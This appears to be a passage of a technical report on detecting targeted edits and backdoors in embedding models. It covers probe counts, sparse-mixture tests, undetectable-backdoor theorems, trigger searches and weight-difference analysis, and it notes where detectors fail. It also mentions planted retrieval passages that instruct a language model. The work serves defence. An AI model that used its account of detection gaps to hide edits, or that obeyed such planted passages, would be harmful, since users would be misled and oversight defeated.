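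The defender therefore needs only one hit. The probability that a random probe misses the affected texts is 1−δ, so the probability of at least one hit in n probes is

$$1-(1-\delta)^n$$

For a 95% chance of at least one hit, (1−δ)ⁿ must fall to 0.05, so n = ln(0.05)/ln(1−δ), or about 3/δ when δ is small. When δ is 0.0001, the defender needs 29,956 probes, while the pooled MMD test needs on the order of 100 million.

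| Edit sparsity δ | Probes for a 95% chance of a hit, paired | Order of probes for pooled MMD (1/δ²) | Chance of a hit with 10,000 paired probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 10 thousand | over 99.99% |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 1 million | over 99.99% |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 100 million | 63% |
| 0.000001 | 2,995,731 | 1 trillion | 1% |
| 0 | no number is enough | no number is enough | 0% |

A defender who has both sets of weights can easily run 30,000 probes. Running three million short queries is a lot of work but still possible, and a trillion is not feasible. If the probes come from a fixed log of a million queries, the defender can sample without repeats, and 950,000 probes then have a 95% chance of including any particular query.

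On a remote service, the vector for a given text can vary between calls, so each text may need several calls. With five calls per text, a budget of 30,000 calls covers only 6,000 texts, and the chance of a hit at a δ of 0.0001 drops from 95% to 45%.

In this noiseless setting, no other test on random probes can beat the paired comparison. If none of the probes is an affected text, the edited model's outputs are identical to an unchanged model's, so no test can tell the two apart. The pessimistic view is therefore right that every test on random probes needs at least about 1/δ of them. But the much larger figure of 1/δ² comes from discarding the pairs, which a defender with a reference model doesn't need to do.

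Even the MMD works far better if the permutation test swaps the labels "reference" and "suspect" only within each probe, instead of shuffling them across all probes. Swapping two identical vectors changes nothing, so the unaffected probes add no noise. If the edit moves every affected vector by the same amount in the same direction, six hits give a p-value of 2/64, or about 3%. At a δ of 0.0001, the defender needs roughly 105,000 probes for a 95% chance of at least six hits. That is more than three times the number needed for a single hit, but about a thousandth of the pooled figure.

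The last row of the table is the strongest case for the pessimistic view. Suppose the probes are English news headlines and the target queries are Korean questions about one product. No headline is a target query, however many the defender uses. The headlines can therefore reveal the edit only through its footprint, the change it causes on inputs other than its target queries. If the footprint reaches 1% of the headlines, the defender needs 299 of them for a 95% chance of including at least one affected headline. If it reaches none, δ is zero and the models agree on every probe.

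The two views disagree about the value of δ. On the optimistic view, training also affects unrelated text, so δ is close to 1 for a sensitive comparison, however many target queries there are. On the pessimistic view, δ is only about as large as the target queries' share of the probes. The sampling arithmetic is correct either way, but δ can't be derived from it. δ is larger than that share if the edit also covers paraphrases of the target queries, or if it shifts other vectors, even too slightly to change any search result.

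### Finding a few large distances among many small ones

The single-hit rule fails when unaffected probes also have positive distances. This happens when a remote service's vectors vary from call to call, or when a developer has fine-tuned the model for an honest purpose. The defender then has one distance per probe, nearly all caused by background variation, and has to judge whether a few are too large to have the same cause.

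Statisticians call this sparse-mixture detection. The review *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) gives its general form, a contamination model in which background observations follow a distribution F and affected observations follow a distribution G. The defender can estimate F from control distances, measured between repeated calls to the reference model or between the reference model and models known to be harmless.

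The rank-sum test, also called the Wilcoxon test, is one of two standard tests that perform badly here. It compares every control distance with every suspect distance and calculates the proportion of pairs in which the suspect distance is larger. If nothing has changed, the expected proportion is one half. An edit that affects a share δ of the probes can raise it by at most δ/2, no matter how far the affected vectors move. With 10,000 distances in each group, the proportion varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.0041. If δ is 0.001, the edit adds at most 0.0005, which is too little to distinguish from chance variation.

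The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative distributions, which give the share of distances below each value. An edit can widen this gap by at most δ. With 10,000 distances per group and a 5% false-alarm rate, the gap must reach about 0.019 to be significant, far above a δ of 0.001. *On the exact Berk-Jones statistics and their p-value calculation* (Moscovich, Nadler and Spiegelman, 2013) explains that the threshold is so high because a cumulative distribution varies most by chance near the median. The largest gap therefore tends to occur there, and it can mask a smaller gap in the tail that would be statistically significant by itself.

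Both tests lose their power when δ falls below about 1/√n. Among n ordinary probes, the number above a typical cutoff varies by chance by roughly √n. An edit adds at most nδ, which is noticeable only if it is larger than √n. At a δ of 0.0001, that takes on the order of 100 million probes, as with the pooled MMD. Huang (2020), in *Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures in a Two-Sample Problem*, proves that the rank-sum test becomes powerless as √n·δ goes to zero, and finds that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test has no power in the sparse regime either.

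Higher criticism avoids this problem by looking for an excess in the tail. The name comes from a story that the statistician John Tukey told his students in 1976. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague remarks that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed comparing the share of significant results with the share that chance predicts. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, extended the comparison from one significance level to all levels α up to some limit, and took the largest result:

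$$\mathrm{HC}^{*}=\max_{\alpha}\;\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\big(\text{share of probes significant at }\alpha-\alpha\big)}{\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}}$$

To apply it, the defender first converts each probe's distance into a p-value, the probability that background variation would produce a distance at least as large. Suppose ten of 10,000 probes are affected and all ten have p-values below 0.0001. At the 5% level, the defender expects 500 significant probes by chance and finds about 510, which gives a score of only 0.44. At the 0.01% level, the defender expects one by chance and finds about 11, which gives a score of 10. In large samples, the score for an unchanged model is close to √(2 ln ln n), or about 2.1 for 10,000 probes.

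The method also works when none of the affected probes stands out individually. Donoho and Jin analyze background scores that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and affected scores that follow the same distribution shifted upward by μ. They write the affected share as n^(−β) and the shift as μ = √(2r ln n), where β measures rarity and r measures strength. For β between 1/2 and 1, detection is possible if r exceeds

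$$\rho^{*}(\beta)=\begin{cases}\beta-\tfrac12, & \tfrac12<\beta\le\tfrac34\\[2pt](1-\sqrt{1-\beta})^2, & \tfrac34<\beta<1\end{cases}$$

Every test fails below this boundary, even one designed with full knowledge of δ and μ. Higher criticism succeeds everywhere above it and doesn't require either value, which makes it useful to a defender, who doesn't know how many queries an attacker chose or how far those queries' vectors moved.

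If an edit affects ten of 10,000 probes, β is 3/4 and the boundary is a shift of 2.1 standard deviations. The largest of 10,000 background scores is typically around 4. The boundary is a large-sample limit, so a real test on 10,000 probes needs a clearly larger shift than that.

A simpler test uses only the largest distance. Donoho and Jin show that this maximum test has the same detection boundary as higher criticism when β is at least 3/4, which means at most ten affected probes out of 10,000. It is weaker when more probes are affected. With 40 affected probes out of 10,000, the boundary is a shift of about 1.36 for higher criticism and 1.58 for the maximum. A defender who expects only a few affected probes loses little by using the maximum.

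Huang's version of higher criticism takes the background distribution from a control group instead of assuming it is known. Huang also analyzes a tail-run test that a defender could do by eye. The defender sorts the control and suspect distances together from largest to smallest and counts the suspect distances that come before the first control distance. If the groups are the same size and nothing has changed, a run of five or more has a probability of about 1/32. Like the maximum test, the tail-run test works best when very few probes are affected.

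Higher criticism has a practical weakness with the smallest p-values. Moscovich and colleagues point out that it scales each deviation by its standard deviation, which is a poor guide for these p-values because their distribution is heavily skewed. They recommend a statistic that Berk and Jones proposed in 1979, which calculates how improbable each p-value is for its rank (smallest, second smallest and so on) and takes the most improbable result. This statistic has the same large-sample boundary as higher criticism.

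All of these methods depend on large distances being rare when there is no edit. Suppose that on some remote service one text in 1,000 flips between two vectors, as one title did on OpenAI's service. Among 10,000 probes, about ten would have large distances without any edit. An edit that moved ten other probes by the same amount would raise the count to 20. If the control group also has ten large distances, the difference is only 1.8 times its standard deviation, which is borderline evidence. Benign fine-tuning causes a similar problem if it moves some vectors much further than others.

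Reducing each pair of vectors to one distance also discards information. Kotekal warns that higher criticism needs a one-number summary of each observation, and that it isn't clear such a summary can always preserve what matters. For example, an edit that pushes its target queries toward the same document moves their vectors toward one point. Higher criticism would not distinguish ten moderately large shifts toward that point from ten equally large shifts in random directions, though the first pattern is far more suspicious.

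With suitable scores, a defender can reduce the number of probes needed from 1/δ² most of the way to 1/δ, but not below it. In Kotekal's general analysis, as in the simpler normal case, detection is impossible when β exceeds 1, where the expected number of affected probes, nδ, tends to zero.

### What a better kernel can recover

A defender might try to improve the pooled MMD test by changing its kernel. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x−y‖²/σ²), whose bandwidth σ determines how close two vectors must be to count as similar. Most users set σ to the median distance between vectors in the pooled sample. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya note that this choice performs poorly when the two distributions differ at a scale much larger or smaller than the median.

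The effect on power can be large. One experiment in *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) used samples of 150 points from two-dimensional normal distributions. It set the alarm threshold to give a 5% false-alarm rate on a pair of distributions that counted as acceptably close, then measured power on a pair that was further apart.

| Bandwidth, as a multiple of the median distance | Power of the MMD test |
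|---|---|
| 0.1 | 79% |
| 0.3 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 77% |
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 4% |

The test detected the difference a third of the time with the usual kernel width and nine times out of ten with a narrower one. With a width of twice the median, it did worse than a test that raises alarms at random 5% of the time.

A narrow kernel would also be better for detecting a targeted edit, at least in one situation. Unrelated texts typically have vectors far apart, at a distance of about 1.41 if they are at right angles, whereas the query in the retrieval example moved by 0.358. If all the affected texts had nearly the same vector and moved together by that amount, the squared MMD between their old and new vectors would be 0.124 with a bandwidth of 1.41 and 1.26, ten times as much, with a bandwidth of 0.358. But this gain depends on the affected vectors being close together. With 100 unrelated target queries,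 most pairs of affected vectors are too far apart to be similar under a narrow kernel, and most of the gain disappears.

The defender doesn't know the right bandwidth, so combining several is a sensible precaution. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya combine five Gaussian kernels, with bandwidths from half to twice the median, and adjust for the overlap between their results. In simulations with 100 samples from each distribution, the combined test had much higher power than a test with one kernel. It also beat a single kernel whose bandwidth they had tuned on twice as much data. When they compared noisy images of the digits 1, 2 and 3 with images of 1, 2 and 8, a single kernel did about as well as the combination at low noise but clearly worse at high noise.

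These gains come from experiments in which a large part of the distribution changed. In the digit experiment, a third of the images changed, which is thousands of times the share that a targeted edit might affect. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya's theorem on rare changes also covers the combined test, whose power likewise stays between the false-alarm rate and 100% when δ shrinks as 1/√n. Combining a fixed set of kernels can reduce the constant in front of 1/δ², perhaps by a lot, but it doesn't change the exponent.

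Other modifications improve on the MMD for other kinds of difference. According to *Regularization vs. Convolution in Kernel-Based Hypothesis Testing*, a test with a fixed kernel is not optimal for detecting differences of a given size under some other standard measures, but two separate modifications make it optimal. In *Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026), the MMD had the highest power on smooth differences between distributions, and a test that combines several statistics had nearly as much. A defender who doesn't know what kind of difference to expect therefore loses little power by using such a combination.

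None of this restores the pairing, so no combination of kernels can detect a swap of two probes' vectors. Kernels also can't detect an edit if the sample contains no text that the edit affects.

### Tests that have to work against every attacker

The arithmetic so far assumes a particular δ and a particular kind of change. A broader argument for pessimism is that no detector can work against every possible attacker. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem of this kind for backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a model shows only on certain inputs.

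In their setting, an attacker replaces a share γ of N training samples with samples from another distribution, and someone trains a model on the result. A detector has to decide whether the training data contained a backdoor. Its risk is the probability that it gets this wrong when clean and backdoored data are equally likely, so guessing has a risk of 1/2. Pichler and colleagues define four types of detector, each with at least as much information as the one before:

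| Type | What the detector receives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The trained model and some additional clean samples |
| 1 | The training data itself and the clean samples |
| 2 | The training data and the exact distribution of clean data |
| 3 | The training data, the clean distribution and the attacker's distribution |

Type 0 corresponds to the real problem. The other types make it easier, so anything that is impossible for Type 2 is also impossible for Types 0 and 1.

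Type 3 has complete knowledge of both distributions, and its limits come from sampling alone. If P₀ is the clean distribution and P_b the attacker's, its risk R satisfies

$$R\;\ge\;\tfrac12-\tfrac{\gamma N}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_b)$$

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The product γN is the expected number of altered samples, just as δn is the expected number of affected probes. If γN is 0.1, even a detector designed with full knowledge of the attacker is wrong at least 45% of the time, because the data usually contain no altered sample.

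Pichler and colleagues' main theorem concerns Type 2 detectors, which have information about clean data but not about the attack. The result depends on the size of the alphabet, the set of values that one training sample can take. If the alphabet is infinite, then for every Type 2 detector there is some clean distribution and some attack for which it does no better than guessing. This holds even if the only attacks allowed are those whose distribution is very different from the clean one. The proof uses the fact that samples from a huge alphabet rarely repeat, and without repeats the detector can't distinguish certain altered datasets from clean ones.

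For a finite alphabet, the theorem gives a minimum number of training samples. With a 10% risk and a total variation distance of at least 0.999, the minimum is about 10 for Iris (a small table of flower measurements), about a billion for Adult (a table of census records), and 10⁹⁴² for MNIST (images of handwritten digits). Detection is possible if the alphabet is small enough, but the number of training samples needed to guarantee it grows as 1/γ², the same rate as in the pooled MMD test.

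The theorem rules out only universal detectors. A detector that does no better than guessing against one attack may do very well against others, and Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that detection methods succeed in specific cases. They conclude that a detector needs assumptions about the attacker or the data. They also prove that a detector with enough clean samples can do almost as well as Type 3 for restricted families of distributions in which it can learn to recognize unusual data. Their practical criticism of existing work is that almost all evaluations of backdoor defenses use only backdoored models and don't report how often the defense flags a clean one.

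The result doesn't apply directly to a targeted edit, because it concerns poisoned training data and a detector that has no trusted copy of the model. A defender with a reference model has a much easier task, because a paired comparison works whatever the size of the alphabet. But a defender who sees only outputs still has to assume something about the target queries or the edit's footprint, because no finite set of probes can cover every text an attacker might choose.

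### When no efficient search finds a difference

Having a reference model doesn't guarantee detection either, at least in theory. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a malicious trainer can give any classifier a backdoor such that no efficient algorithm, without the attacker's secret key, can find a single input on which the original and backdoored models differ. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them.

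This is a stronger obstacle than sparsity. With a δ of 0.000001, a defender who sends three million random probes will probably find a difference. Under the theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues, a defender who can query both models and choose each probe based on earlier answers still has practically no chance of finding one with any realistic amount of computing. The theorem covers only outputs, so it doesn't rule out detecting a change by comparing hashes of the two models' files.

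The backdoor in this result responds only to inputs prepared with the secret key, which is why others can't find them by chance. A targeted edit to an embedding model has to work on queries that ordinary people type. The defender can type those queries too, so the edit can't have the same cryptographic protection. Its protection is that the defender doesn't know which queries to try, and a defender who can guess which subject the attacker cares about may need far fewer than 1/δ probes.

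## The view that detection needs chosen probes or access to the weights

The third view holds that the defender is wrong to pick probes without considering what an attacker would want, as the first two views assume. A targeted edit is useful to an attacker only if it affects queries that people will type, and it has to change the weights somewhere. The defender should therefore test the queries that are worth attacking or, if they have the model file, inspect the weights.

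### Probes that an attacker would care about

The defender's own query log is the obvious place to start. An edit that changes nothing for the queries in a complete log hasn't affected any of the defender's users yet. If the defender compares the two models on the whole log, it doesn't need the hit-probability formula, because the probes then include every logged target query.

A log doesn't contain future queries, though. An attacker might target questions about a product that isn't on sale yet, or a rare question where a wrong answer would do serious harm. The defender can write some of these questions in advance. A hospital, for example, could list 1,000 questions about drug doses and have a language model paraphrase each one five times, which makes 6,000 probes including the originals.

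Such probes don't have to match the attacker's wording. Dai and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each target query and sent them to edited versions of Contriever, an open embedding model. The attacker's passage still reached the top five results at least 99% of the time on all three question sets. Attackers have reason to want edits this broad, since they can't know how a user will phrase a question. But the breadth also helps a defender who has guessed the target question without knowing its exact wording.

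### The cost of comparing a whole query log

Comparing models on a log of ten million queries should take little compute. A model performs about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so a model with 500 million weights needs about ten billion operations for a ten-token query and about 10¹⁷ for the whole log. A graphics processor that sustains ten trillion FP32 operations per second would finish in under three hours per model.

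Comparing the top search results takes more work, because the defender also needs each model's vectors for the documents. For a collection of one million passages of 200 tokens each, the estimate is:

| Step | Operations per model | Hours per model |
|---|---|---|
| Embed 10 million queries | 10¹⁷ | 2.8 |
| Embed 1 million passages | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 5.6 |
| Score every query against every passage | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 0.6 |

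The total for both models is about 18 hours, or $36 if the processor rents for $2 an hour. Real hardware could easily be several times slower on short texts, but the comparison would still be affordable. With 100 million passages, embedding the documents would take about 23 days per model on one processor. A defender who already runs the reference model has half of the required vectors in their search index.

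The defender can also skip most of the scoring. If the documents' vectors haven't moved, the defender needs to re-rank only the queries whose vectors moved by at least half the gap between their two best scores.

A change in the vectors shows up even if the attacker's passage isn't in the collection yet. Search results show which passages a query now retrieves, and a person can judge whether they fit the query. In the experiments of Dai and colleagues, the planted passage was an instruction to the language model, unrelated to the query's subject, so anyone who read the two side by side would notice the mismatch. A planted passage that gives a plausible but false answer would be much harder to spot.

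The user of a remote service can make the same comparison only if they saved the old vectors before the change. Ten million vectors, each with 1,024 four-byte entries, take up only 41 gigabytes. If the suspect model is a fine-tune, nearly all of the vectors will have moved. The comparison then gives the defender a ranking of queries to examine, but doesn't settle whether the model contains a targeted edit.

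### Secret markers

Researchers used chosen probes on image classifiers well before anyone worried about edited embedding models. *TamperNN* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) considers a company that installs a classifier on remote devices and can then see only the label it returns for each image. Before installation, the company prepares a secret set of images, called markers, whose labels are likely to change if anyone alters the model, and records those labels. It later checks whether the installed classifier still returns the same ones.

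Le Merrer and Trédan compared ordinary test images with several kinds of marker on three small networks that recognize handwritten digits. They altered the networks by quantization, compression, fine-tuning and watermarking. Fewer than 2% of the ordinary images changed label in any of these trials. Images they had nudged just across the border between two labels changed label much more often, up to 86% on one network.

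Images made of random black and white pixels also worked well, because someone who secretly alters a model tries to preserve its behavior on realistic inputs but has no need to preserve it on nonsense. The same reasoning could apply to targeted edits. About 46% of the random images changed label on a classifier with a backdoor, compared with 5% of the test images. If the labels change independently, ten random images would detect that backdoor 99.8% of the time, and ten test images would detect it 42% of the time.

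By analogy, an edit that preserves the vectors of ordinary queries might still move those of random token strings. This is a guess, because Le Merrer and Trédan tested only image classifiers, but such strings take almost no effort to add to a set of probes.

Markers can't distinguish an attack from a legitimate update. Le Merrer and Trédan count any change the owner didn't make as tampering, including fine-tuning and quantization. Their markers also missed a very light compression that lowered accuracy by 0.02%, because none of them changed label.

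### Searching for a hidden trigger

A defender who has the model file can use optimization to search for the right probe. Most such detectors look for a trigger, a short piece of text that activates a backdoor wherever it appears. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assimilation Matters*, built a detector called AMDET for the text encoders of CLIP and two related models, which map captions and images to comparable vectors. In the backdoors they studied, adding a trigger such as "zzzz" to a caption makes the encoder return a vector close to one the attacker chose, whatever the rest of the caption says.

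AMDET relies on a side effect of such triggers. Inside the encoder, each of a text's N tokens has its own vector x. The average similarity between them is

$$\mathrm{Sim}_X=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\cos(x_i,x_j)$$

This average is typically around 0.8 for text that contains a trigger and clearly lower for ordinary text. The difference comes from attention, the mechanism by which each token takes in information from the others. In a backdoored model, attention concentrates on the trigger, so all the tokens take in the same content.

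AMDET inserts an artificial vector, rather than words, at the start of ordinary captions and adjusts it step by step to make the tokens' vectors as similar as possible. It also pushes the encoder's output away from both its output for the plain caption and a trusted reference model's output for the altered caption. If it finds a vector that does all this on nearly every caption, the model may have a backdoor. OpenAI's official CLIP also has such vectors, although nobody planted them. AMDET therefore checks how the score changes around the vector it found, because the score tends to change smoothly and regularly around planted triggers but not around natural ones.

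Wang and colleagues tested AMDET on 1,800 backdoored models and 1,800 benign fine-tunes, with triggers of one to 15 tokens. On average, 92% of the models it flagged had a backdoor, and it flagged 89% of the backdoored models. A scan took five to six minutes on a consumer graphics card. AMDET still flagged about 97% of backdoored models when attackers who knew the method tried to evade it. But when Wang and colleagues removed the trusted model from the search, it flagged none of the backdoored models, so the method depends on having a trusted model for reference.

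If each group contained as many clean models as backdoored ones, AMDET's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 13% of the clean CLIP and LongCLIP fine-tunes and none of the clean SigLIP ones. At a rate of 13%, a scan of BGE-M3's 544 fine-tunes would produce about 70 false alarms.

### Why a whole query is harder to recover than a trigger

AMDET assumes a universal trigger, which overrides any text around it. A targeted edit responds to a whole query, such as "What is BGE M3?", and there may be no fragment that has the same effect in other sentences. If there is none, the search can't use thousands of captions at once, because only the target query and its paraphrases give any signal.

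The number of candidates is also far larger. BGE-M3 has a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens, so a program could try every one-token trigger, but there are about 10⁵⁴ sequences of ten tokens. Most are nonsense, but even if grammar and sense left only 30 choices for each token, about 600 trillion sequences would remain.

An edited query also doesn't look abnormal by itself. A trigger stands out because it cancels the meaning of everything else in the text, whereas a target query's vector lies among those of ordinary queries. Dai and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to find an edit to a few queries by reconstructing the trigger, but they cite earlier research for this and didn't test it themselves.

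Even ordinary triggers can be hard to recover. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that gradient-based searches in a public competition on language models had a recall of about 0.16, no better than guessing random sentences. The best later method that works by running the model identified 36 of 41 backdoored models without a false alarm.

*CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) detects backdoors triggered by a style or sentence structure, which a search for particular trigger words would miss. It adjusts a text classifier's weights slightly until a few sample texts get a chosen wrong label, then checks whether other texts get that label too. In a backdoored model, they tend to, because the adjustment activates the hidden behavior. The average F1 score was above 0.90, and a scan of 49 popular models on Hugging Face found one that probably had a backdoor.

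This method would be hard to apply to document search. A classifier has only a handful of labels, and Zeng and colleagues run the test for every pair. With an embedding model, any document could be the attacker's target, so a collection of a million passages would require a million tests. An edit confined to one query also creates no general behavior for the adjustment to bring out.

### Recognizing edited facts in language models

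Another approach, used with language models, is to learn from examples what an edit looks like. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) describes a classifier that examines one fact at a time. The researchers changed facts in two language models with four editing methods. They then asked about each fact in different words and recorded the model's internal state at the last token and the probabilities of its 1,000 most likely next tokens.

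Trained on only 63 edited and 63 unedited facts, the classifier had F1 scores from 54% to 98%, depending on the model, the facts and the editing method. It did best on ROME, a method that alters a single weight matrix, because ROME leaves the model unusually confident about the edited fact. It did worse on edits by methods that use a second network to compute the weight changes.

The classifier can also work across related models. In one test, after training on the experimenters' own edits to an original model, it reached an F1 score of 95% for ROME edits in an instruction-tuned version, against 96.6% within the same model. But using it requires knowing the editing method and the original model, and having a list of facts to examine. That work leaves open how to determine whether a model contains any edit at all.

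For embedding models, the main obstacle is the list of target queries. A defender could edit their own copies of BGE-M3, record the internal states and train a similar classifier, but they would still have to supply that list. With it, they could compare the two models' vectors directly. The classifier would be useful mainly when benign fine-tuning has moved all the vectors and the defender wants to know which movements look like edits.

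A later method needs no list of facts. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, trained a model to identify an edit's new answer, such as "Glasgow", from the edited weight matrix. For single ROME edits, its accuracy was 99% on GPT2-XL and 91% on Qwen2.5-7B. The method doesn't need the original weights, but it does need 600 example edits for training. Its accuracy was below 3% on edits made with AlphaEdit, a method designed to leave other knowledge intact.

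Edits made by the same method share some structure. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found that switching off one fixed set of weights reversed more than 70% of ROME and MEMIT edits that they had not used to choose the set. (MEMIT edits many facts at once.) A defender can therefore prepare for an attack if they know its method, but otherwise may look for the wrong pattern.

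### Comparing singular values

Other weight-based checks use the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each piece multiplies the input's component along the direction v_i by the singular value σ_i, which is the piece's strength, and adds that multiple of the direction u_i to the output. The rank of a matrix is the number of nonzero singular values, and its spectrum is the list of singular values from largest to smallest.

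An edit sometimes dominates the edited matrix. In GPT2-XL, Youssef and colleagues found that the matrix's strongest component pointed in almost the same direction as the ROME edit, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. Removing the 11 strongest components restored the original answer for about 94% of the edits. In Llama 3, the similarity was only 0.20. AlphaEdit, the method that takes the most care to preserve other knowledge, was also the hardest to see in the strongest components. Youssef and colleagues got the best results for it by removing 475 components from each edited matrix in GPT2-XL and 2,162 in Llama 3.

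Dai and colleagues tested whether a defender who knows which layers of an embedding model were edited could detect the edit from those layers' singular values. They compared the layers in the original Contriever, the edited version and a benign version fine-tuned on MS MARCO. In all three, the largest singular value made up about 1% of the sum of the singular values, and the squares of the top 32 made up about 20% of the sum of all the squares. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical spectra, was about 0.000008 between the edited and original layers. Dai and colleagues concluded that editing doesn't cause detectable spectral changes.

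This check does not detect even a complete, benign fine-tune. Training on MS MARCO changed how Contriever ranks documents, but the summary figures are the same to two decimal places. The check would therefore be expected to miss a small edit too, so this result is little evidence that the edit is well hidden.

The check also compared the spectra of the matrices, not the spectrum of their difference. A small example shows how much this matters:

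$$W=\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&9\end{pmatrix}\qquad W'=\begin{pmatrix}10&0.5\\0&9\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix W has singular values 10 and 9, and the edited matrix W′ has 10.06 and 8.94. The difference W′ − W has singular values 0.5 and 0, so the edit has rank one. Someone who saw only the singular values of W and W′ might well dismiss the change as noise. In general, no singular value can move by more than the largest singular value of the difference.

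Some changes leave the spectrum unchanged. Swapping the two rows of W changes the output for almost every input, but the singular values are still 10 and 9. The spectrum does not include directions, much as a pooled MMD test does not use information about which vector belongs to which probe.

### Subtracting the reference weights

A defender with both files can subtract one from the other, matrix by matrix. If the edit is the only change, the difference is zero for every matrix the attacker left alone. In the experiments of Youssef and colleagues, ROME changed one matrix, MEMIT and AlphaEdit changed five, and another method, MEND, changed six. Full fine-tuning changes nearly all of them, so the number of altered matrices helps distinguish a targeted edit from full fine-tuning.

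The defender can then decompose the difference. Suppose that it has only one piece, σuvᵀ. For an input x to that layer, the layer's output changes by

$$\sigma\,(v\cdot x)\,u$$

The size of the change depends on how strongly x points along v. The defender can run the query log through the reference model, record each query's x at that layer and sort the queries by the size of v·x. The edit changes that layer's output most for the queries at the top. If those queries all concern one company or one drug, the defender knows which subject to investigate, even if the exact target queries aren't in the log.

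*Watch the Weights* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models. It takes the strongest directions of the weight difference, records how ordinary prompts align with them, and flags any later prompt that falls outside the usual range. This detected all five models with planted backdoors in one set of tests. When the method used the fine-tuned matrices alone instead of the difference, it still caught every backdoor prompt in two of the models. In another two it caught only 6% to 7%, while flagging about 10% of ordinary prompts. The method has to see a triggering prompt before it can flag one, so its success on an embedding model would again depend on the query log.

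Another way to use the directions is to translate them into words. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) takes the four strongest output directions from each of two weight differences per layer and finds the tokens that each direction makes a language model more likely to produce. Embedding models don't produce tokens, so a defender could instead look for the documents whose scores rise most when the model's internal state moves in a given direction. No published study tests any of these methods on an edited embedding model. Since Dai and colleagues' edits are low-rank updates to a few layers, subtracting the original weights should easily reveal them in an otherwise unchanged copy of Contriever.

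### How fine-tuning, merging and quantization blur the difference

Subtracting the original weights is most useful on a file that is supposed to be an exact copy. A hash would already show that such a file had been changed, but subtraction also gives the number, location and direction of the changes. On a community version, the difference includes the developer's legitimate changes as well.

LoRA fine-tuning is the easiest case to confuse with a targeted edit, because its updates are low-rank by design and developers often apply them to only some of the matrices. If a legitimate update has rank 16 and an edit adds a rank-one component, the total rank is at most 17, which isn't suspicious because developers choose the rank freely. The edit may not be among the strongest components either. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) mentions a LoRA detector that translates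 the strongest direction into tokens. The backdoor's output appeared among the top tokens mainly when a larger share of the training data was poisoned. Another detector, TRACE, needed examples of backdoored updates to reach an average AUC of 0.72. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* doesn't need such examples, because it compares the suspect model with clean fine-tunes of the same base model.

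Merging combines the weights of several fine-tuned models, often by averaging them. If one of three models contains an edit, the average contains the edit at a third of its strength, mixed with the other two models' updates. The decomposition then returns the original updates separately only if their directions are at right angles. Some separation may still be possible, since *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) describes a method that could locate and reverse a single fact in language models with 100 edits. But that method targets a particular fact, and a defender may not know which query to look for.

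Quantization adds a small rounding error to every weight, so the difference between the two models' weights is nonzero in every matrix and has nearly full rank. For a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with weights between −0.2 and 0.2, the largest singular value of the rounding errors is about 0.03 at 8 bits and about 0.5 at 4 bits. An edit much weaker than the errors can't be distinguished from them.

A defender who knows how the developer quantized the model can undo much of this damage by quantizing the reference the same way before subtracting. Unchanged weights then round to the same values and cancel. For a fine-tune, the defender can subtract the version from before the suspected edit instead of the original model, if the developer has published that version.

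## How far a targeted edit spreads to other queries

A defender who can't guess the target queries or find the edit in the weights can still detect it by its effect on other queries. How far the edit appears to spread depends on how small a movement in the embeddings the defender can detect. The optimistic view that it spreads widely and the pessimistic view that it spreads only a little can therefore both be right about the same edit.

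### The algebra of a footprint

In the simplest case, an edit adds a rank-one matrix uvᵀ to one weight matrix. As in the weight comparison above, this shifts the layer's output for an input vector k by u(v·k). Suppose v points along the target query's own vector k* at that layer. Another query, with a vector k of the same length, then moves by cos(k, k*) times as much as the target. A paraphrase with a cosine of 0.9 gets 90% of the shift, and only a query exactly at right angles to the target gets none. (In a real model, each token has its own vector, and an edit with several components adds several such shifts.)

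Unrelated queries are rarely at exact right angles. In 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.03, positive or negative. If the target query moves by 0.358, as in the earlier retrieval example, and later layers pass the movements on in proportion, an unrelated query typically moves by about 0.011. The edit sparsity δ then depends on the defender's threshold:

| Smallest movement that counts | Share of unrelated queries affected (δ) | Probes for a 95% chance of a hit |
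|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 93% | 2 |
| 0.01 | 38% | 7 |
| 0.03 | 0.8% | 371 |
| 0.05 | 0.001% | about 300,000 |
| 0.139 | practically none | more than any query log contains |

A defender who runs both models in FP32 on one machine can use the threshold in the first row. If one model runs in BF16, the threshold has to be nearer 0.01. The last row shows the movement needed to change the top result in BAAI's example, so two arbitrary probes can expose this kind of edit even if no unrelated search result changes.

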